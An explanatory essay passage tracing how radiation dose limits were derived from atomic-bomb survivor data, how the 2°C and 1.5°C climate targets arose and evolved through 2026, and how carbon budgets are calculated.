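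In the Life Span Study, researchers in Hiroshima and Nagasaki have followed about 120,000 people since 1950. About 94,000 of them were in one of the two cities when it was bombed, and the rest were residents who were away. The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006) describes two groups of survivors of similar size, one that was within 2.5 km of the point beneath the explosion and another that was between 3 and 10 km away and received almost no radiation.

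Nobody in the cities was wearing a dosimeter, so researchers had to estimate each survivor's dose. Interviewers asked survivors where they had been and what had shielded them from the bomb. Physicists then calculated how much radiation reached that spot and how much the walls, the roof and the person's own body absorbed.

The researchers learn of cancers from death records and from tumour registries, which also include patients who recover. *Cancer Incidence in Atomic Bomb Survivors. Part II* counted 8,613 solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood) among 79,972 people between 1958 and 1987. A tumour caused by radiation looks like any other, so statisticians have to compare people with different doses but the same age and sex:

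cancer rate at dose D = background rate × (1 + r × D)

Here r is the excess relative risk, the proportion by which each unit of dose raises the background rate. Upton's *Risk Estimates for Carcinogenic Effects of Radiation* gives r as 0.41 per gray for deaths from cancers other than leukaemia, based on data up to 1985. (For gamma rays, one gray is one sievert.) In a group where 100 people would otherwise die of these cancers, a dose of 0.5 Gy to everyone would raise the number to about 120.

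Some 5,900 of the survivors in that analysis had died of cancer, and radiation accounted for an estimated 340 of those deaths, although nobody can tell which ones. The study started five years after the bombs, so it missed the earliest leukaemias, and people who lived through the blast, burns and hunger may have been hardier than most.

### Fewer neutrons at Hiroshima

The bombs released gamma rays and neutrons. Neutrons do more damage for the same absorbed energy, so analysts multiply the neutron dose by a weighting factor, often 10 or more. The 1965 dose estimates included a large neutron dose at Hiroshima. They relied partly on weapons tests in the Nevada desert, where the dry air lets more neutrons through than Japan's humid summer air.

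American and Japanese scientists largely completed a replacement system, DS86, in 1986. Its neutron dose estimates were small in both cities, while its gamma dose estimates were higher than the old ones at Hiroshima and slightly lower at Nagasaki. Suppose the old system had given a Hiroshima survivor 0.4 Gy of gamma rays and 0.1 Gy of neutrons. With a weighting factor of 10 for neutrons, the total is 1.4 Sv. If the new system gives 0.5 Gy and 0.01 Gy, the total is 0.6 Sv. The number of cancers has not changed, so the estimated risk per sievert more than doubles.

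Those doses are invented, and the real effect across both cities was smaller. Upton calls the resulting risk "somewhat larger". After the revision, the risk per unit of dose no longer differed significantly between the cities. But the revision also left scientists without useful human data on neutrons.

### More cancers as the survivors aged

Leukaemia appeared within a few years of the bombs and became less common after the first decade. Solid cancers took ten years or more to appear, and then kept increasing. Between 1975 and 1985, the estimated number of cancer deaths due to radiation rose from 205 to 340.

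Analysts had to choose between two models to predict how many more deaths would follow. In the additive model, radiation adds a fixed number of deaths a year at every age. In the multiplicative model, it raises the background rate by a fixed proportion, so the extra deaths increase as people reach the ages at which cancer is common. The table illustrates the difference with deaths from cancers other than leukaemia among survivors who were 10 to 19 years old in 1945.

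| Age at death | Death rate at 1 Gy, relative to no dose | Extra deaths a year per 10,000 people at 1 Gy |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 1.66 | 2.0 |
| 40–49 | 1.59 | 5.8 |
| 50–59 | 1.68 | 13.9 |

The ratio hardly changed over three decades, while the number of extra deaths rose sevenfold. The National Research Council's *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (BEIR V, 1990) concluded that the additive model was "no longer tenable".

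The choice of model greatly affected the predictions. In 1988 a United Nations committee estimated that if 10,000 people each received 1 Gy, the resulting cancers would eventually kill 400 to 500 of them under the additive model and 700 to 1,100 under the multiplicative model. Much of each estimate was a forecast, because most survivors were still alive and those irradiated as children were only just reaching the ages at which cancer becomes common.

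Another group gave some reason to doubt that the ratio stays constant for life. About 14,000 patients had received X-ray treatment for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammation of the spine. Between 5 and 25 years after treatment, their deaths from most cancers were 38% above normal, but after 25 years the excess was only 7%. Upton could not explain why the patients differed from the bomb survivors.

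### Risk per sievert

BEIR V estimated that a single dose of 0.1 Sv to the whole body gives the average person an extra 0.8% chance of dying of cancer, or about 8% per sievert. Its risk estimates were roughly three times those of the previous American report, from 1980, for solid cancers and four times for leukaemia. Part of the increase for solid cancers arose because the 1990 committee assumed that risk rises in a straight line with dose, whereas the 1980 committee had used a curve that is shallower at low doses. After allowing for this, the National Research Council found that the two estimates for solid cancers differed by a factor of about two.

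Upton chaired both the BEIR V committee and the task group that advised the ICRP on cancer risk. The two bodies also relied mainly on data from the same atomic-bomb survivors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The new system in *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) used a slightly lower risk for workers than for the public, because the public includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation.

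| Estimate | Fatal cancers per 10,000 people who each receive 1 Sv | Reduced for slow exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP, 1977 | 125 | Yes |
| National Research Council, 1990 | about 800 | Only for leukaemia |
| ICRP, 1990, whole population | 500 | Yes, halved |
| ICRP, 1990, workers | 400 | Yes, halved |

Chance alone left wide margins. For men, the 90% confidence interval around the BEIR V figure ran from about 500 to 1,200 deaths.

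### Halving the risk at low doses

The survivors received their doses almost instantly, but workers receive theirs over decades, which may give cells time to repair the damage. The ICRP therefore divided the risk measured in survivors by 2, a divisor called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor.

One argument for it assumes a curve that bends upwards:

risk = aD + bD²

At very low doses the second term is negligible and the risk is aD. A straight line drawn from zero to the risk at a high dose D is steeper, and overstates the low-dose risk by a factor of 1 + (b/a)D. If a and b are equal, with doses in sieverts, a line drawn from zero to the risk at 1 Sv gives twice the true risk at low doses.

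Animal experiments supported a reduction. Radiation was between 2 and 10 times less effective at causing cancer when the dose was low and delivered slowly, and the ICRP chose a factor of 2, the cautious end of that range. The human evidence was much weaker. Leukaemia among the survivors followed a curve like the one above, but deaths from other cancers rose in a straight line up to 3 Gy, which gave no reason to halve the risk estimate for low doses. Women who had many chest X-rays, each with a small dose, mostly had about as much breast cancer per unit of dose as the bomb survivors. Some evidence did support a reduction. Patients who received radioactive iodine for diagnosis developed few if any extra thyroid cancers, far fewer than X-ray data predicted, although this may be partly because the iodine spread its dose differently within the gland.

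In its next review, in 2006, the National Research Council chose a factor of 1.5, which makes the estimated low-dose risk a third higher than a factor of 2 does. The NRC wrote in 2026 that the factor is a matter of scientific judgement, which is fair. It also wrote that the factor has had no practical effect on recommended limits, but that is hard to reconcile with the calculations behind the 1990 limit.

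### From 50 mSv to 20 mSv

At 4% per sievert, a worker who received the full 50 mSv would add

0.05 Sv × 0.04 per Sv = 0.002

or 20 in 10,000 for each year of work. The same calculation had given 5 in 10,000 in 1977. Even the average worker, at about 5 mSv, now had an added risk of 2 in 10,000, twice the death rate that had defined a safe industry. The commission's earlier argument for 50 mSv no longer worked.

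Returning to 5 in 10,000 would have required a limit of 12.5 mSv. The commission instead looked at risk over a whole career and judged that nobody should accumulate much more than about 1 Sv. It recommended an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one of them. Over 47 years, from age 18 to 65, the old and new limits compare as follows:

50 mSv a year: 2.35 Sv × 0.04 = 9.4%

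20 mSv a year: 0.94 Sv × 0.04 = 3.8%

The estimated risk to workers had risen three- or fourfold since 1977, but the ICRP cut the limit only by a factor of two and a half. It therefore accepted a somewhat higher risk at the new limit than it had thought it was accepting at the old one. It had also aimed to keep its recommendations as stable as the new information allowed.

Without the factor of two, 20 mSv a year would carry a lifetime risk of about 7.5%, and the limit would have to be 10 mSv a year to bring that back to 3.8%. BEIR V, which did not halve the risk of solid cancers, estimated that 10 mSv a year throughout a working life would kill 3% of workers, each of whom would lose about 16 years of life.

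The public limit of 1 mSv a year has a different history. In 1977 the ICRP suggested that people would probably accept a yearly risk of between one in a million and one in 100,000. At a risk of 1% per sievert, 1 mSv a year gives one in 100,000, the top of that range. The commission nevertheless allowed 5 mSv in a year, expecting the average yearly dose over a lifetime to be much lower, and made 1 mSv its main limit only in 1985.

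By 1990 the estimated risk from the same 1 mSv was one in 20,000 a year, five times the top of the range, but the commission kept the limit. It now pointed out that people receive about 1 mSv a year from natural sources, excluding radon, and that this amount varies from place to place. This comparison shows that the limit is close to ordinary exposure, but not that it is safe. According to BEIR V, 1 mSv a year from birth would cause 56 cancer deaths per 10,000 people, thousands of times the one-in-a-million risk that the FDA accepted for residues in meat.

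### Why the United States kept 50 mSv

The ICRP reported in the draft of its next recommendations that nearly all countries had written the 1990 limits into law. The United States adopted only some of them. In 1991 the NRC finished a long revision that based its rules on the 1977 system. It adopted the 1 mSv public limit because the ICRP had already published it in 1985, but declined to lower the worker limit, citing its regulatory experience.

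Timing was part of the reason. NEA (2019), a report from the OECD's nuclear agency, recounts that the American delegation was still asking in 2009 how much it had "cost" other countries to implement the 1990 advice. By then, the NRC's staff had recommended bringing American rules closer to the international ones. In 2012 they asked permission to start preparing a case for a lower dose limit for workers, and the commissioners refused. When the staff invited comments on other changes in 2014, most replies were unfavourable, largely because the writers doubted that the safety benefits would justify the costs. The NRC abandoned the whole revision in 2016 and concluded that its existing rules gave adequate protection.

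The cost argument has some force, because few American workers receive doses near 50 mSv, and a lower limit would not change the doses of the rest. For the same reason, most employers could easily comply with a lower limit. It would protect the few workers who receive large doses year after year, for whom the American limit allows a lifetime risk two and a half times that allowed elsewhere. The NRC could reach its decision without disputing the survivor data.

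### The 2002 doses and the 2007 recommendations

Some physicists suspected that DS86 had lowered the neutron doses for Hiroshima too much. A further joint review produced a new system, DS02, in 2002. It largely confirmed the low neutron doses and raised the gamma doses slightly, which cut the estimated risk of solid cancer by about 8%, a far smaller change than those of the 1980s.

*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* replaced the 1990 system but kept its dose limits. The commission raised its risk estimate for breast cancer, lowered the one for inherited disease, and left the one for cancer overall about the same. It also kept the factor of two.

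### The shape of the curve

Longer follow-up has made the survivor data more informative at low doses. By 2000, survivors who had received less than 100 mSv showed a statistically significant increase in cancer, and the upper confidence limit for any threshold was about 60 mSv. *Studies of the mortality of atomic bomb survivors, Report 14, 1950-2003* (2012) covered 86,611 people, 58% of whom had died, and its best estimate of the threshold for solid cancer was zero.

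The straight-line relationship between dose and cancer has become less certain. Grant, Brenner and colleagues (2017), in *Solid Cancer Incidence among the Life Span Study of Atomic Bomb Survivors*, added eleven years of diagnoses, up to 2009, and adjusted for smoking. Among women, cancer rose in a straight line with dose. Among men the line bent upwards, with an excess of 20% at 1 Gy but only 1% at 0.1 Gy, where a straight line would predict 2%. The data therefore fit the factor of two quite well for men at that dose, but do not support it for women.

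There is no obvious biological reason for such a difference between the sexes. Further analysis found that the bend is not specific to men and also appears in deaths. It seems to depend on which cancers the analysts group together and on how old people were in 1945. Such a bend would mean that the linear model overstates the risk at low doses, but it would not establish a threshold, because the curve could keep flattening as the dose falls and still reach zero risk only at zero dose.

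## The 2°C and 1.5°C climate targets, 1975 to 2026

The ICRP could recalculate the risk of radiation as more bomb survivors developed cancer. Climate scientists have no comparable group to follow, because no modern society has lived on a much warmer Earth. The first people to propose a limit on global warming looked instead at how warm the planet had been in the geological past.

### From a side remark to a proposed limit

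In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus described a chain from burning fuel to the carbon dioxide in the air, then to the climate, and finally to human life. The uncertainty grew at each link. Estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ran from 0.6 to 2.4°C, and the effects on people were even harder to predict. Without an estimate of the damage, Nordhaus couldn't work out how much carbon dioxide was too much, so he stopped at its concentration in the air and calculated the cheapest way to meet "arbitrary standards" for it. He called this way of setting controls "simple and unsatisfactory".

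Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) quotes a passing remark by Nordhaus, from a pair of papers in the 1970s, that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He claimed only that nobody has any record of what happens beyond that range, not that harm begins there. He measured warming from the temperature of the 1970s, a few tenths of a degree above the pre-industrial level that later targets use.

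In 1990 researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute looked for measurable limits on sea level, carbon dioxide concentration and temperature. They suggested a temperature limit of 2°C but warned that warming beyond 1.0°C might set off "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and cause widespread damage to ecosystems. Negotiators took up the 2°C limit. Warming passed 1.0°C in the mid-2010s.

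Two years later, governments signed the UN climate convention, which commits them to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The convention does not define "dangerous", so someone still had to set a numerical limit.

### The tolerable window

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), an expert panel that advises the German government, did so in 1995, just before the convention's first conference in Berlin. Most studies at the time started from emissions and predicted the climate. WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) worked backwards. It first set limits on the stress that nature and society could bear, then worked out which climates would stay within those limits and which emissions would produce such climates.

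The council started from two principles, the preservation of creation and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. For the first, it took the range of global average temperatures over the recent geological past, which had shaped today's plants and animals. The coldest figure was 10.4°C, in the last ice age, and the warmest was 16.1°C, in the Eemian, the warm period before it. The council widened this range by half a degree at each end, to between 9.9 and 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, so the remaining room was

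16.1 + 0.5 − 15.3 = 1.3°C

The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, which brings the total to 2.0°C.

The second principle limited the speed of warming. Economists believed that climate damage and adaptation costing 3 to 5% of the world's economic output would seriously disrupt society, and the council set its limit at 5%. Doubling carbon dioxide by the end of the twenty-first century meant warming of about 0.2°C per decade, which most studies estimated would cost only 1 to 2% of output. But those studies left out droughts, floods, storms and the way environmental problems can make one another worse. The council judged that with these included, warming of 0.2°C per decade would probably cost the full 5%. It gave no calculation for this figure, which was two and a half to five times the published estimates.

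Warming of 0.2°C per decade would use up the remaining 1.3°C in 65 years. The council thought ecosystems would adapt less easily as the climate approached the edge of the window, so the tolerable rate of warming had to fall to zero at 16.6°C. Using a simple climate model, it calculated that cutting global emissions by a little under 1% a year for more than 150 years, after a five-year transition, would be enough to stay within the window.

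The council used the Eemian as its starting point, much as toxicologists use the NOAEL. Toxicologists then tighten the limit by dividing by 100, whereas the council loosened it by adding half a degree. The council described this widening as a precaution, but its aim was to avoid exaggerating the cuts that governments would need to make, and it deliberately drew all the boundaries generously for that reason.

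An Eemian climate would also be harmful today. Sea level was probably 5 to 10 metres higher than it is now, but there were no coastal cities to flood. Plants and animals survived Eemian temperatures, which is some evidence that their descendants could too, but it is poor evidence about how ports and farms would fare.

The council (WBGU) openly acknowledged the weakness of its analysis, calling it a "Gedankenexperiment", or thought experiment, in the English summary of *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, later used the window to illustrate the method, assuming that cutting greenhouse gas emissions by more than 4% a year would be economically too painful.

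### Adoption, 1996 to 2010

In 1996, the European Union's environment ministers, including Germany's Angela Merkel, became the first political body to adopt the 2°C target. They also said that carbon dioxide should stay below 550 parts per million, about twice the pre-industrial level. Scientists now expect a doubling to eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, so carbon dioxide could stay below that limit while warming passed 2°C. Later agreements kept only the temperature limit.

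The United States resisted the 2°C target for more than a decade. At the 2008 summit of the G8, a group of large economies, American diplomats reportedly removed references to 2°C from a draft Merkel had proposed. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding treaty. A group of leaders produced a short accord that recognised the case for staying below 2°C but did not commit any country to the emissions cuts this would require. The following year, in Cancún, governments formally adopted the goal of holding warming below 2°C.

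The governments at Cancún adopted the 2°C goal provisionally. According to AirClim (2025), they also agreed to review it with a view to strengthening it to 1.5°C.

### How 1.5°C entered

The pressure for a lower limit came from small island states, which had campaigned for 1.5°C at Copenhagen under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Much of the Maldives, Tuvalu and Kiribati lies only a metre or two above the sea. A limit based on what ecosystems in general could tolerate, or on damage equal to 5% of world output, was irrelevant to their governments. Tuvalu's whole economy is too small to affect a world average noticeably. The German council had noted in 1995 that island states and Bangladesh would suffer far more than the average.

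The review took the form of an expert dialogue between 2013 and 2015, in which more than 70 scientists and other specialists answered questions from government delegates. European officials and advisers had long called 2°C a "guardrail", as did WBGU (2003). The dialogue's final report rejected the implication that warming is safe up to that limit, because serious damage was already happening at much lower temperatures. It proposed calling 2°C a "defence line" that governments should defend strictly, though less warming would be preferable. The report said the science on 1.5°C was less robust than the science on 2°C, but still advised pushing the defence line as low as possible.

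The new metaphor changed the meaning of the limit but not the number. Calling the limit a guardrail implies that a harm threshold lies somewhere beyond it, while calling it a defence line allows for people already being harmed at lower levels of warming.

In December 2015 the Paris Agreement combined the two figures, committing governments to holding warming "well below 2°C" and to pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The wording satisfied both camps but was somewhat unclear, since nobody defined "well below" and "pursuing efforts" only means trying.

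### The comparison that came afterwards

At Paris, governments also asked the IPCC for a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, which it published in October 2018. Scientists had done little work on that level before, and most had studied either 2°C or much greater warming. The report gave these estimates, among many others.

| Effect | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Further loss of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | more than 99% |
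| People exposed to a severe heatwave at least once every five years | about 14% | about 37% |
| Arctic Ocean almost free of ice in summer | about once a century | at least once a decade |
| Extra heat on the hottest days in temperate regions | up to about 3°C | up to about 4°C |

In a world of 8 billion people, the gap between 14% and 37% is more than 1.8 billion people. The relative difference is even larger for surviving coral reefs. Between a tenth and a third of today's reefs would remain at 1.5°C, and less than a hundredth at 2°C. But most reefs would die even at 1.5°C, so it is hard to call that level of warming safe.

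The IPCC's comparison is good evidence that 1.5°C of warming is much less harmful than 2°C, but it does not establish that the limit should be 1.5°C rather than some other temperature. Governments had chosen both temperatures in advance, and a comparison of 1.2°C with 1.5°C would presumably have favoured 1.2°C in the same way. The island states got 1.5°C into the treaty by arguing that their countries would otherwise disappear, and the detailed evidence came three years later.

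### Whether the number is arbitrary

Political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks the 2°C target has lost what scientific basis it had. In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, he traces the German council's temperatures to an obscure 1987 analysis and replaces them with newer ones. In 2021 the IPCC estimated, with medium confidence, that the last warm period had been 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Pielke adds the council's half degree to the lower figure and concludes that, by the council's own method, the target should be 1°C, which the world has already passed.

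That conclusion depends on which end of the range he uses:

0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0°C

1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5°C

1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0°C

The top of the IPCC's range gives 2°C again, and the middle gives 1.5°C, the other Paris number. The same method can also produce a limit that the world has already exceeded, so it is not precise enough to choose among the three. The new evidence therefore does not refute the old target, but it hardly supports it either.

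His argument about how the number has been used is stronger. Politicians treated 2°C as something scientists had discovered, although the inventors of the window had written in 1999 that their results were provisional and that they did not expect everyone to accept their value judgements. Knutti and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2016, describing the target as informed by science but resting on a value judgement about how much damage, to whom, is acceptable.

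A climate target can be useful even if it doesn't mark a known threshold for harm. Jaeger and Jaeger's defence of 2°C as a focal point draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate with the other person. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station has no special merit as a meeting place except that each person expects the other to think of it. Nearly 200 governments face a similar problem when each must decide how far to cut emissions, and a round number they all know helps them compare plans and criticize those that fall behind.

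Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office compares 2°C to a speed limit. The danger of a given speed depends on the car, the driver and the weather, but setting a separate limit for every journey would be unworkable, so the authorities use their judgement to pick one simple number. The comparison works well for the choice of number but less well for enforcement. Police can fine a driver who speeds, but no country alone controls the global temperature, so none can be caught exceeding the limit.

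The focal-point argument explains why governments need a number and shouldn't change it often, but not why the number is 2°C, since 3°C is just as round. It also doesn't fully explain the Paris Agreement, in which governments added a second focal point, 1.5°C.

AirClim argues that the goal did influence national policies, and the trend in forecasts gives this some support. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that negotiators discussed in November 2026, put expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full, against more than 4°C in some projections from before the Paris Agreement. That comparison overstates the agreement's effect, because it compares the worst of the old forecasts with promises that governments may not keep. Solar power also became far cheaper in those years, partly because of climate policy and partly for other reasons.

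### Costs and benefits on either side of 2°C

In 1975 Nordhaus hoped that later work would replace his arbitrary standards with optimal ones. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, which, like the ICRP's equation for radiation protection, is meant to find the point at which the combined cost of prevention and remaining damage is lowest.

Estimates of the economically optimal warming limit have fallen on both sides of 2°C. In 2018, Nordhaus's model gave an optimum of about 3.5°C in 2100. Hänsel and colleagues (2020), in *Climate Economics Support for the UN Climate Targets*, updated the climate science and damage estimates in the same model, then ran it with many experts' views on how much weight to give to future generations. About three quarters of those views led to an optimal path consistent with 2°C, and about a third to one consistent with 1.5°C. A 2023 version of Nordhaus's model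 gives an optimum a little under 3°C.

Much of the disagreement comes from the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs for each year of delay. Damage of $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $20 billion today at a rate of 4%, and as about $138 billion at 2%. The lower rate gives the same damage seven times the weight, which justifies much deeper emissions cuts. Economists can estimate the rate from financial markets, but whether a market rate should be used to value people who are not yet born is an ethical question. Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of making this value judgement more explicit than a round-number target does, but the optimum still depends on the judgement.

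### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave its opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. The General Assembly had requested it after a campaign by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. Island states had inserted 1.5°C into the 2015 Paris Agreement as an aspiration, alongside the older 2°C limit. The court read the agreement together with later conference decisions, in Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023, in which governments had resolved to pursue 1.5°C. It concluded that 1.5°C had become their agreed primary temperature goal.

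The court also limited governments' discretion over their climate plans. Each plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the goal, and governments must make serious efforts to carry it out. A state that fails in these duties may have to change its conduct, and to pay compensation if a claimant can show that the failure caused harm. The opinion is advisory and not directly binding, but national judges can draw on it.

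These are duties about conduct. A state that neglects its plan can break the law even while warming is below 1.5°C, and no state breaks the law merely because warming passes that level. In the strict sense, 1.5°C is therefore a target rather than a limit, though nearly everyone calls it a limit. The legal duties also continue after warming exceeds 1.5°C.

### "The point of return"

That day is close, as long-term warming now stands at 1.4°C, according to Carrier Management (2026). Single years have been hotter, but scientists judge the target by averages over decades. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had still called a larger breach of 1.5°C "very likely within the next decade". In September 2026 the agency published a report on overshoot, a temporary rise above a temperature limit. According to Eos, this was the first time the agency had described staying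 below 1.5°C as impossible rather than unlikely. The agency's director, Inger Andersen, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above".

UNEP published its next annual Emissions Gap Report, "The point of return", on 21 October. The report calls the breach "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In the best case UNEP still considers feasible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then declines.

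According to the executive summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, this path has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. Global emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or 5.7% a year. The IPCC's illustration of the tolerable window had treated 4% a year as too painful, though clean energy is much cheaper now. Countries' current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15% over the same ten years. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

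Returning to 1.5°C also depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century and storing it permanently. That is about eight years of emissions at the present rate, and UNEP acknowledges that nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible. A path that keeps warming below 2°C without aiming to return to 1.5°C would peak at about 1.9°C. Peak warming under the two Paris goals now differs by only 0.1 or 0.2°C, so the main distinction between them is whether warming later falls back to 1.5°C.

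### What a target does once the world exceeds it

If a worker exceeds the annual radiation limit, the employer can move that person to other work and an inspector can penalise the employer, but nobody can take similar steps when the planet exceeds a temperature target. The target can still serve as a reference point for bringing temperatures back down, and Andersen insists that it remains the goal.

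One reason to take her seriously is that most climate damage grows gradually. Climate scientist Andrew Weaver told PBS that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided still reduces damage. UNEP estimates that every five more years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. The case for cutting emissions is therefore about as strong at 1.6°C as it was at 1.4°C, but someone who took 1.5°C for a harm threshold might wrongly conclude that it was too late for cuts to help.

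But some of the damage will outlast the overshoot. An ice sheet that has begun to collapse may not stop when the temperature falls, and extinct species do not return. Debra Roberts, who helped to write the September report, told Health Policy Watch that going back to 1.5°C "doesn't mean we return to the same world we left". According to the report, "the collapse of habitability has already begun" for low-lying islands, so a promise to return to 1.5°C by 2100 is least useful to the governments that fought hardest for that limit.

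Another danger is that the target may never be recorded as missed. In its October report, UNEP measures countries' pledges against the new overshoot path, which assumes that deep cuts start in 2025. On that basis, the pledges for 2035 fall short by 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Against the path in the previous year's report, which assumed that cuts began in 2020, the shortfall would have been 25 billion tonnes. Updating the starting point therefore removed more than a third of the gap. UNEP had good reason to update it, since cuts can no longer start in 2020, and it published both figures. But if every missed deadline leads to a new path with a higher peak, governments can remain "aligned" with 1.5°C indefinitely while the planet warms.

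Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticized the September report for saying little about phasing out fossil fuels. In November, Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to "irrecoverable overshoot"* (2026) warned that the world may not be able to return from overshoot unless governments start cutting emissions quickly.

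### No pact at Antalya

Governments had a chance to respond at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The draft of 19 November expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C. It reaffirmed governments' resolve to limit the size and length of any overshoot but gave no figure for either. It also planned a high-level discussion of the subject at the following year's conference.

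The conference did not adopt this "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the final version, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for insisting on such a reference. Their account, which comes from a network that campaigns for developing countries, says many of these countries were willing to accept the text despite its weakness on finance.

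Neither account attributes the collapse to the temperature goal. The Paris Agreement remains in force with both of its targets, and the governments at Antalya argued mainly about the fuels they would have to give up to meet either one.

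## Carbon budgets: turning a temperature target into a cap on emissions

A government that has agreed to a temperature target still has to work out how much coal, oil and gas its people can burn. In 2009, three groups of climate scientists made that calculation much simpler when they found that the peak warming from carbon dioxide depends almost entirely on the total amount people ever emit, and hardly at all on when they emit it. Each temperature target therefore corresponds to a limit on total emissions, and the part of that limit not yet used is the carbon budget.

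### Why the total matters more than the rate

Myles Allen's team at Oxford estimated that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon would most likely warm the planet by 2°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. People had already emitted about half of that since industrialisation began. Burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a trillion tonnes of carbon becomes 3,670 billion tonnes of the gas. According to *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), the team concluded that emitting more slowly would not prevent dangerous warming unless emissions eventually stopped.

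Malte Meinshausen and colleagues calculated that the risk of exceeding 2°C would be 25% if the world emitted no more than 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 and almost none afterwards, according to *On the way to phasing out emissions*, a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. In *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, Damon Matthews and colleagues reported that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming however much is already in the air, and that this warming then stays roughly constant for decades to centuries.

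This simple result comes from complicated processes that nearly cancel out. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps less heat than the one before, because the effect follows the logarithm of the concentration. Going from 420 to 560 parts per million has about 30% less effect than going from 280, the pre-industrial level, to 420. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of them, so more of each tonne stays in the air. After emissions stop, the oceans keep removing carbon dioxide, which tends to cool the planet, but they also keep warming in response to past emissions, which roughly offsets the cooling. These effects may not cancel out so closely at much higher total emissions.

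Within the range that matters for policy, emitting 50 billion tonnes a year for 20 years causes about as much warming as emitting 10 billion a year for a century. Ray-Chaudhuri had found the same pattern in irradiated fruit flies. For carbon dioxide, however, the linear relationship is between total emissions and temperature. It doesn't show how much harm each degree does, so a carbon budget is only as well justified as the temperature target behind it.

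### A quantity that governments can count

The 2009 finding made a temperature target enforceable in principle. No country controls the global temperature, but each can count the fuel its people burn. Governments can divide a fixed total of emissions into national shares, as they do with fishing quotas, and check whether any country has exceeded its share. The European Union's old ceiling of 550 parts per million was less useful for this because the concentration also depends on how much the oceans and forests absorb. The eventual warming at a given concentration is also more uncertain than the peak warming from a given total of emissions.

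Emissions from forests are harder to count than emissions from fuel. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update of the IPCC's main figures, Forster, Walsh and colleagues compare governments' own greenhouse gas inventories with scientists' estimates. For 2023 the inventories add up to the equivalent of 45.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 10.6 billion tonnes less than the scientists' total. Most of the gap arises because managed forests grow faster in air that contains more carbon dioxide, and governments subtract the extra carbon these forests absorb from their emissions. Scientists treat that absorption as part of nature's response and have already allowed for it in their estimate of warming per tonne. If governments used their own inventories to track a budget that scientists had calculated, they would count the absorption twice and could exceed the budget without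 noticing.

### Calculating what is left

The formula for the remaining budget is

budget = (T_limit − T_now − T_other) / k − E − F

T_limit is the temperature target, and T_now is the warming people have caused so far, averaged over a recent decade. T_other is the further warming expected from everything except carbon dioxide. The coefficient k is the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide. E is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted since the middle of that decade, and F allows for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, which releases carbon.

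For a target of 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues put warming so far at 1.24°C, future warming from other causes at 0.10°C, and k at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes:

1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C

0.16 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 356 billion tonnes

356 − 213 − 7 = 136 billion tonnes

The published figure, calculated from unrounded inputs, is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so at that rate the budget would last a little over three years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half the present rate, so the budget would last twice as long and emissions would have to reach zero early in 2032.

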